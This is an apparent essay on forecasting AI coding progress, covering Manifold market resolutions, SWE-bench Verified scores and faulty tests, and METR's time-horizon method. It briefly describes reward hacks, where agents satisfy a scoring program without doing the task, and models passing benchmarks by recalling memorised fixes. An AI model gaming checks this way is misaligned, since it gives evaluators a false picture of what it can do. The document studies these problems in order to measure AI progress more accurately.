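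Both judges also thought the decision was close. Grugett wrote that "you can make the case for either" answer. Manifold lets a creator resolve a YES/NO market to a percentage when the outcome lies in between. At 40 per cent, for example, each YES share would pay Ṁ0.40. But the site generally recommends a full YES or NO, and both creators chose one.

### Forecasting the judge

As in Grugett's market, traders were forecasting the judge's decision, and the abilities of coding agents mattered only as far as they affected it. A trader in mid-December might have been 80 per cent sure that agents met the written criteria but, after reading the comments, thought there was only a 20 per cent chance that vluzko would agree. If the trader also assumed that vluzko would never say YES to agents that fell short, the chance of a YES resolution was 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent. At a price of 25 per cent, this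 trader should have bet on NO, despite believing that the right answer was YES.

The low price was a poor defence of the resolution. Vluzko treated it as a consensus that agents were not good enough, but it would have been just as low if traders thought that agents were good enough and vluzko was strict. They had reason to think vluzko was strict, since vluzko had told them in March that existing AIs could not replace junior staff. The consensus was also not especially strong, since traders still gave YES a one-in-four chance on 14 December.

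Real-money traders have the same problem when voters decide how a market resolves. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), prices on exchanges where token holders settle disputes mix the chance of the event with expectations about the ruling, and casual readers cannot tell the two apart. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a market on whether US forces would enter Iran. Traders agreed that an operation to rescue the crew of an F-15E fighter did not count and pushed the price close to zero, but the UMA system then resolved the market YES. A statistical test of trading skill would class the people who bought NO as unskilled losers, although they had read an ambiguous rule sensibly.

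Such disputes are rare overall. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counted 2,358 disputed markets on Polymarket, less than 1 per cent of those settled through UMA. But much of what people bet on there has an obvious outcome, such as the winner of a match, so the dispute rate is probably much higher for questions that depend on how a term like "entry-level" is defined.

A single person judges each Manifold market, and traders can study and question that person. Some creators make this easier. The blogger Zvi announced in *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules* that he may resolve a market early if it trades above 95 or below 5 per cent and he agrees with the price. Like vluzko, he gives weight to agreement between the price and his own view, but he told traders beforehand and set a much more extreme threshold. Grugett has recommended that traders who dislike a creator's decisions stop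 betting in that person's markets. This advice is most useful to people who bet often enough to learn which judges are strict.

Vluzko has since written a question that depends less on anyone's impression of an agent. In Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9*, traders forecast how many years will pass between one model beating a set of hard engineering benchmarks and companies no longer hiring people for the core work of software engineering. That work is nearly the same loop as in the earlier question: opening tickets, pulling a branch, writing and testing code, and submitting pull requests. The question can still resolve if a few small companies or government departments keep hiring people to do it. By 1 February 2026 only five people had traded on it, for a total of Ṁ70, so its estimate of 8.1 years means very little.

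## Forecasts of the top SWE-bench Verified score

A forecast of a benchmark score takes less judgment to resolve than one that depends on words like "regularly" or "entry-level". Anyone can look up the best published result on SWE-bench Verified, and people on several sites have forecast it. Most of their forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high. A few months later, the score jumped to a level that had seemed barely reachable because of the benchmark's known faults.

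### How an agent earns its score

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how these problems work. Each one pairs a GitHub issue with the pull request that fixed it. The agent gets credit only if its change passes every test in two hidden sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and they catch changes that break something else.

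One of the problems comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which allows letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so a username ending in a line break passed the check. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

Many of the original problems were less fair than this one, because some tests rejected correct fixes and some descriptions left out things the tests required. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three people checking each, and in August 2024 it released the 500 they kept as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that there were 93 reviewers.

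Each problem is now worth 0.2 percentage points. The score measures a whole agent, which is a model plus its scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and runs its work loop). In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got about 33 per cent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, when the best public scaffold known to use that model scored 62.2 per cent. Maintainers reject some patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

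### The top score from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the benchmark's creators reported that the best model they tried, Claude 2, solved about 2 per cent of the full set. The top score on Verified then rose as follows:

| Date | Top score | Model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 49% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Start of December 2024 | 55% | Amazon Q Developer |
| End of December 2024 | 62.2% | An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
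| Spring 2025 | 70% | not named |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| April 2026 | 93.9% | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 9 June 2026 | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 |
| 24 July 2026 | 96.0% | Claude Opus 5 |

The early figures come from the background to Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* and from AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, a progress report on a forecasting survey. Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5* reported the 80.9 per cent score as a record. OpenAI described this as a gain of only six points in six months and thought progress had slowed. Anthropic then released Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners (in April 2026, according to Data Science Dojo), and its score raised the record by 13 points.

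R&D World (2026) lists that model's score beside those of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which is a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards and scored 95.0 per cent. Both models appeared with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported an average of 96.0 per cent over five trials, or about 480 of the 500 problems. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 no longer reported Verified scores, only scores on other versions of SWE-bench.

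People disagree about which results belong in such a table. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a score of 71.7 per cent, but AI Digest excluded it because, by its account, o3 had five attempts at each problem and only the best one counted. Metaculus settled its question *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) on 30 June 2025, but about two months later OpenAI still put the state of the art at 74.9 per cent. Presumably Metaculus accepted an agent with a more elaborate scaffold, while OpenAI was tracking model launches. The number of problems also varies. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 because some would not run reliably on its machines. Epoch AI leaves out 16 for the same reason, and found that omitting them would have changed one model's score by only 0.1 points.

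### The 2024 questions and the choice of variant

In March 2024, before Verified existed, the Metaculus user romeodean (2024) asked in *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* for the year's best result by agents that weren't told which files to edit. The 25 forecasters' median was 30.9 per cent, close to the actual result of 29.4, which fell just below the range from 29.44 to 34.77 that Metaculus gives as the middle half of the combined forecast. The question stayed open until 31 December and forecasters could update as results came in, so a median from the spring would be a better test of foresight.

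Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench* covered the same year and resolved NO, although the top score on Verified had reached 62.2 per cent. A commenter, evidently the person running the market, had proposed switching the question to Verified unless traders objected, but the market stayed with the full set. If it had switched, it would have resolved YES. A trader who predicted every score correctly but assumed that "SWE-bench" meant the version that labs were quoting would have lost. Only 16 people traded, for a total of Ṁ470.

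SWE-bench Verified is easier than the full set partly because OpenAI removed problems that no agent could fairly solve. The full set has 2,294 problems, the figure given in Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate*. Readers could confuse the two sets there too, because the market's text describes the full set while AI companies usually report scores on Verified.

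Later variants have made the name "SWE-bench" even more ambiguous. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 96.0 per cent on Verified and 89.5 per cent on Multilingual, which has 300 problems in nine programming languages. It scored 79.2 per cent on Pro, which requires larger changes to actively maintained code, and 59.4 per cent on Multimodal, where the issues include screenshots and design mock-ups. A question about whether Opus 5 would exceed 90 per cent "on SWE-bench" could therefore have resolved YES based on Verified or NO based on any of the other three.

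### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI trends, included the best Verified score for 2025 in a survey with 421 respondents. Manifold hosted the same question as *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, with AI Digest deciding the outcome. Metaculus hosted two versions under that title, and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team ran the one labelled (2025) for nine days. Pimpale and colleagues made a statistical forecast for January 2026. The actual result was 80.9 per cent.

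| Forecast | Date made | Participants | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 | up to 421 | Median 88% |
| Harvard group on Metaculus | 9 to 17 February 2025 | 10 | Median 94.2%, middle half 90.5 to 96.9% |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Early 2025 | statistical model | 87% with the best scaffolds, 54% with a simple one |
| Metaculus | Uncertain | 5 | Median 79.8%, middle half 74.5 to 85.4% |
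| Manifold, AI Digest's question | 29 October 2025 | 51 traders, Ṁ57,000 | 59% chance of 75–85%, 36% chance of more |
| Manifold, rival question | 30 October 2025 | 17 traders, Ṁ37,000 | Expected score 85.4% |

The Metaculus figure was the closest, but it can't show how forecasters reacted to o3 because its date is uncertain. One record dates the stored copy to 21 December 2024, just after OpenAI's announcement, and another to November 2025. With only five forecasters, it would be weak evidence even if the date were certain. A copy from June 2026, after the year's results were public, shows a Metaculus estimate of 81.8 per cent. AI Digest has forecasts from before and after the announcement and found that the later ones were generally higher, but it published that comparison for two other benchmarks, not for SWE-bench.

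The Harvard forecast was the furthest off. Three-quarters of its probability was on scores above 90 per cent, when the top score AI Digest accepted was still below 70 per cent.

Pimpale and colleagues used no personal judgement about 2025 at all. They began with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The best models' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line with release date, so the researchers extended the line. They then converted ratings into benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve:

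score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to models with known scores. The researchers also tested the method on past data for 38 models and six other benchmarks. Its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. Their six-point miss on Verified was well below that typical error.

Their forecast of 54 per cent for simple scaffolds was much too low. Epoch AI cites a score of 59.9 per cent for GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model, on a leaderboard for agents that have only a command line. The researchers had warned of this kind of error, because almost all the models they based the forecast on came out before companies began training models to reason at length.

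In October, the Manifold market using AI Digest's question put the chance of 85 per cent or more at 36 per cent, and the other Manifold market put it at 61 per cent a day later. Someone could have bought YES in the first market and NO in the second for 0.75 in total, and collected 1 if both markets resolved the same way. But AI Digest's rules, unlike the other market's, excluded runs that cost more than paying a person to do the task and scores inflated by training on the answers. If a lab had announced 86 per cent and only AI Digest had rejected it, the trader would have lost both bets. That risk justifies some gap between the prices, but hardly one of 25 points. The first market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.13 on this event against 0.37 for the second.

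Forecasts of when agents would reach a given score were rather more accurate than forecasts of the score on a given date. In February 2025, the median forecast of nine people on Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) was 29 July, and the question resolved on 30 June. Pimpale and colleagues expected 90 per cent around March 2026, and Mythos Preview passed it in April. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) expected it on 7 January 2026, about three months early. A single release can add 13 points, so a forecast can be badly wrong about the score on 31 December and still nearly right about when agents will reach a threshold.

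### The survey's other results

Epoch AI analysed the whole survey and found that, of its five benchmarks, Verified was the only one on which the median forecast was too high, even though half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

The forecasters were very close on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems on which 1.0 is the level of human experts. Their median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, although the result covers only five of the problems. On Cybench, which consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, they forecast 62 per cent and the best agent scored 82 per cent. Some of them had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might make their models look dangerous. AI Digest had also told the forecasters that the record was 35 per cent, unaware that a US government institute had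 measured 45 per cent.

Respondents' largest miss was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. AI Digest's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because its OpenAI component came from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was around $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting point, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

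These revenues cover far more than coding, so they don't measure the value of coding agents. But they are evidence against the idea that respondents overestimated the Verified score simply because they were too excited about AI.

### Why most forecasts were too high

Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave several reasons for expecting a high score. Coding suits models that reason at length, because a program can check the answer. Companies were working hard to improve on this test, which Anthropic often put first in its announcements. Scores on other benchmarks had tended to climb quickly from the middle of the range to near the top. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, forecast a score of 85 per cent by the middle of that year.

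Epoch AI's analyst thought these arguments were broadly right and found the result slightly puzzling. Part of the explanation may be that scores rise more slowly near the top of the S-curve that Pimpale and colleagues used. Equal improvements take an agent from 50 to 73 per cent, then to 88, and then only to 95. Respondents who forecast 88 per cent expected agents to cut their failures from 45 in every hundred problems to 12. Agents cut them to 19, which is still a reduction of more than half in 13 months.

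Early in 2025, a trader in Manifold's version of the question thought the outcome was starting to depend on how many of the benchmark's problems were wrong. He thought the top score would probably pass 90 per cent if 3 per cent of the problems were wrong, but probably not if 7 per cent were. Epoch AI had estimated 5 to 10 per cent, and its analyst doubted that flawed problems could have kept agents' scores to about 80 per cent.

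OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, makes that explanation more plausible. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. More than half of the faulty problems had tests that required details of one particular solution. For example, an issue in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for diagrams to show type hints. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Other tests covered work that the issue had not requested. One problem in SymPy, a mathematics library, described one bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

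By this count, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4 per cent, are faulty. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6 per cent, not far above the top score of 80.9 per cent at the end of 2025. If that is the real limit, Pimpale and colleagues' curve levelled off too high, at 100 per cent, and respondents who expected saturation near 90 per cent also overestimated it.

But Opus 5 exceeded this limit in July 2026. It failed about 20 problems, so it must have passed at least about 62 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

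### Remembered answers

An agent can pass an unfair test by guessing what it requires, or because the model saw the answer during training. OpenAI first suspected such exposure when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, Django's tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

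To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each problem. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini produced the new pattern for the Django username problem, and the exact lines of the file where it belonged, when given only the problem's ID. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from an astronomy library word for word.

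This kind of recall matters less for the username problem, which any current agent could presumably solve from scratch, than for the problems with unfair tests. OpenAI did not say how many problems the models remembered or how much their scores would drop without this help. AI Digest's rules allowed it to reduce scores inflated by contamination, but it used Opus 4.5's 80.9 per cent as reported. Reducing it would have made the forecasts look even higher by comparison.

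OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting the score and recommended that other companies do the same and switch to SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic held the record at the time, so OpenAI gave up little by stopping, but OpenAI's evidence also cast doubt on its own model's score.

The conclusion is too pessimistic about the jump two months later. According to the reference page *SWE-bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 per cent on Verified and 53.4 on Pro, and Mythos Preview raised these to 93.9 and 77.8. OpenAI had found much less contamination in Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix. The 24-point gain on Pro is therefore hard to explain by memorisation, so much of the gain on Verified was probably real too. Pro scores have risen little since, and Fable 5.1 scored 81.2 per cent in September.

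### The markets on 95 and 97.5 per cent

On 13 December 2025, Manifold's market *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* put 41 per cent on 2026 and 23 per cent on 2027. To reach 95 per cent, an agent would have to solve about 70 more problems than Opus 4.5 had. By Epoch AI's estimate of the benchmark's error rate, an agent that failed every faulty problem could reach 95 per cent only if the true rate was at the low end of the estimate. On that evidence, 41 per cent was high. Only five traders had bet in the market, staking Ṁ597 between them.

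By 9 May 2026, Manifold gave an 82 per cent chance of a score of 95 in 2026. Three more people had traded, and volume had risen to about Ṁ1,500. Mythos Preview had come within five or six problems of that score with almost eight months left, so the new price looks low if anything. Traders still gave 2025 a 1.2 per cent chance, though that year had ended without a score of 95. Correcting that price would have tied up mana for a profit of about 1 per cent.

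A month later, Mythos 5 scored 95.5 per cent, but it is unclear whether that satisfies the market's rules. They require either a peer-reviewed paper on a preprint site (which does not itself do peer review) or an entry on a public leaderboard "or another credible source". A company's report on its own model can qualify only under the last phrase. Rejecting such a report would be strange, since most of the records since August 2025 came from the companies themselves. According to the market's description, a score of 95 per cent would be a sign that agents are approaching strong human engineers at everyday bug-fixing. That is harder to accept now that OpenAI has shown that models have memorised some of the fixes.

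Metaculus had earlier asked about a higher threshold in *When will models hit 97.5% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024). The question opened on 27 September 2024, and Metaculus annulled it within seven weeks, after one person had forecast "49%". A "when" question calls for a date, so this one had probably been set up in the wrong format. To reach 97.5 per cent, an agent could fail no more than 12 problems, so it would have to pass at least 70 of the roughly 82 faulty ones. It could hardly do that by writing good code alone, because many of the tests for those problems reject good code.

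## How METR measures the trend in coding ability

Agents now solve almost all of SWE-bench Verified, so it can no longer measure how much better the next agent is. METR's time horizon, which rates agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, has no maximum score. In March 2025, METR reported that the best agent's horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it has since measured faster growth. That trend has held up well under criticism. The horizons of individual agents are much less certain, and by spring 2026 METR's tasks had become almost too easy to measure them.

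### How long the tasks take people

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They take an expert anywhere from seconds to about 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that checks whether a solution is correct.

METR pays professionals to do most of these tasks and times them, usually giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The professionals have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In the original study, they earned extra for speed or success, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. They failed a task in that study if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

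METR sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, counting only successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person therefore distorts the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29 per cent of tasks that had no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded.

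### How the agents take the test

METR puts a model in a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. The agent works alone until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text. Staff then look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the task, and check whether the limits were too low. The process takes at least one or two weeks per model.

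Six runs of the same agent on the same task usually all succeed or all fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs agreed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if runs were independent. A 50 per cent success rate is therefore closer to being able to do half of the tasks than to having an even chance at each, and rerunning an agent that has just failed often won't help much.

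### From successes to a time horizon

METR then fits a curve to each agent's results, using logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The constant α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the α and β that best fit the observed successes and failures, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones.

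At 50 per cent, the odds are even and the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80 per cent, the odds are 4 to 1 and the left-hand side is 1.386, so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.386)/β) minutes.

GPT-5 makes a convenient example. METR's figures for it in August 2025, recorded by the LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. The longer time is 2.45 doublings of the shorter one. Dividing 1.386 by 2.45 gives a β of about 0.565, and α is then about 4.01. The same curve gives the agent's chances at other lengths:

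| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The curve is shallow, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only 43 per cent, and GPT-5 still has about a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a person a full working day. On this curve, GPT-5 reaches 90 per cent reliability only for tasks of about nine minutes, and 99 per cent for tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

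The two published horizons can also rank models differently. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, the model's 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was a record, but its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Forecasters therefore need to know which horizon a question about "the METR time horizon" uses.

The shape of the curve is an assumption. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared it with a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time. The two methods ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar magnitude, but the curves can differ a good deal away from the 50 per cent point. With an exponential curve and the same 50 per cent horizon as under METR's method, GPT-5 would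 have an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes, but only a 9 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task.

### The record since 2019

The March 2025 paper covered models going back to GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, reached almost an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how METR revised its tasks in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched the software it uses to run the tests, which made little difference to the horizons.

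| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | 95% interval, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32 min to 1 h 46 |
| o3 | 1 h 34 | 2 h 01 | 1 h 14 to 3 h 21 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 | 3 h 34 | 1 h 57 to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 | 5 h 20 | 2 h 50 to 12 h 09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not measured | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

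GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent although the model had not changed. Other recent models rose too, while the two versions of GPT-4 that METR retested fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The trend since 2023 therefore became steeper:

| Start of trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
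| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The long-run figure barely changed, partly because METR kept the old values for the three earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which would explain the change since 2023.

The trend's starting year affects a forecast more than the revision does. Projecting Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes from the start of 2026 to the end of the year gives about 22 hours using the trend since 2019, about 45 using the trend since 2023, and about 120 using the trend since 2024. A trend with a more recent starting year reflects any acceleration sooner, but it relies on fewer models, so one unusually strong release can skew it.

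On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The penalty has the most influence where data are scarce. Here the data are scarcest for the longest tasks, so the penalty most affects the estimates for the best models. The table's figures for Opus 4.5 and earlier models predate the correction. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and quoted it two days after the correction.

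### Running out of long tasks

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes, and it had few that Opus 4.6 failed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that she did not take the model's 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guesses. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, she counted 14 that the model solved at least sometimes and four that it solved reliably.

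This is why its 95 per cent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower, a difference of about 16 months of progress at the rate measured since 2023. The interval is too wide to tell whether Opus 4.6 was on the trend or a year ahead of it. The evidence that it was better than Opus 4.5 is stronger, because both models attempted largely the same tasks and much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

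In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. For the next model, Mythos 5, METR (2026) tried only to set an upper limit. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before. METR concluded that it could not set a limit without more hard tasks. It still judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic, and thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success.

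An obvious remedy is to add more long tasks, but they are expensive. To time four people on one 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for 160 hours of expert work, and its method gets no usable time from a failed attempt. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite. Long projects are also harder to turn into fair tests, because they usually depend on conversations and decisions that a written task leaves out.

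### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new evaluations of public models, published on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

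*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the leading models is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It cites The Information for both figures. They fit the earlier record, since at that rate a horizon of 12 hours in February would have reached about 40 hours in August. But the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks, and the human times for the new set are mostly estimates. The new set's longer tasks let METR measure the best models again, but the results depend even more on people's opinions of how long the work would take.

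METR also tried to test judgement, which its original tasks largely avoided because a program had to score them. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own use. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

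Models improved somewhat at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than the standard a design must meet for METR to use it, since otherwise the rating would contradict the staff's verdict. METR cannot calculate a doubling time from a few tasks graded by its own researchers, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

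The weakness matters for coding forecasts because a test can't show whether a new function belongs in the product or whether the next developer can follow the code. Training by trial and error has improved models most on tasks where a program can check the answers, so forecasters who extend METR's trend line to all of a programmer's work assume that the gains carry over to work a program can't check.

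### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's length as exact, although it often comes from two or three people who completed the task or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in task length included. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

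Failed human attempts have a larger effect on the horizons themselves. If one person finishes a task in three hours and two others give up, METR records three hours, even though a typical professional would need longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. ErnestScribbler also shifted all the human times by as much as individuals differ from one another, which changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

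If the estimates of how long humans take were all too high by the same factor, the doubling time would barely change, because it depends on the ratio between models' time horizons. For example, if every estimate were double the true time, a model listed at one hour would really have a horizon of 30 minutes, and a later model listed at eight hours would have a horizon of four hours. The later horizon would still be eight times the earlier one, which is three doublings.

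An error that grows with task length would be more serious. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, who finish faster than typical ones. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, recent models' horizons would be too low, and the true trend would be faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. METR also uses experts' estimates of task times, mostly for long tasks, and if experts consistently overestimate these times, the published trend is too fast.

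### Whether each doubling is an equal gain

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these steps represent equal gains in ability. They kept METR's results but replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a curve that could rise steeply in some places and slowly in others, which they fitted to 228 tasks and 26 models.

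Their curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for agents. A modest gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 4 minutes to 15, whereas the same proportional increase elsewhere on the curve requires a much larger gain. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, the new estimates differed substantially from METR's, and some fell outside its 95 per cent intervals.

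The flexible curve also better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting, by all 12 measures tried. The improvement is too small to be sure of for most individual models, though the pooled evidence is stronger. For the best models, the curves are nearly the same.

None of this overturns the exponential trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge it. When they plotted each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. This suggests that the chart is a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong. But a straight line fitted up to 30 hours may not hold for tasks that take weeks. Difficulty for agents might level off again there, which would make the horizon jump, or it might rise more steeply.

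Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), arguing that benchmark scores may show which model is better without showing by how much. If so, they cannot establish how fast AI is improving. The flat stretch illustrates this problem, which time horizons only partly avoid. "Can do tasks that take an expert an hour" has a practical meaning that a benchmark score of 74 lacks, and a forecaster can ask when the figure will reach 100 hours. But the measure doesn't show whether the agent will then be twice as capable as it was at 50 hours.

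### Easy-to-check projects and work inside companies

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task in the suite. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that agents' 50 per cent horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Its author, an AI safety researcher, had earlier expected a factor of four. Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is 240 hours, or six working weeks, near the bottom of the author's range for March 2026 of one month to several years.

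This is because an agent can write a large set of tests for such a project and then keep changing its code until they pass. It makes bad decisions along the way, but the tests expose many of them, and it can try again for as long as the budget lasts. The method works well for copying an existing program, because the agent can compare its version with the original. But when an agent chooses the wrong research question, it has no failed test to show the mistake.

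The researcher tried this on two very large software projects, after spending one or two hours writing guidance. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though the code quality was low, some features were missing and the agents occasionally needed reminders to keep going. On a hard machine-learning task, where good ideas mattered more, they made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. These are one experienced user's estimates from a handful of projects, so the factor of 20 is rough. Redwood Research also estimates a much shorter time horizon at 90 per cent reliability than at 50 per cent.

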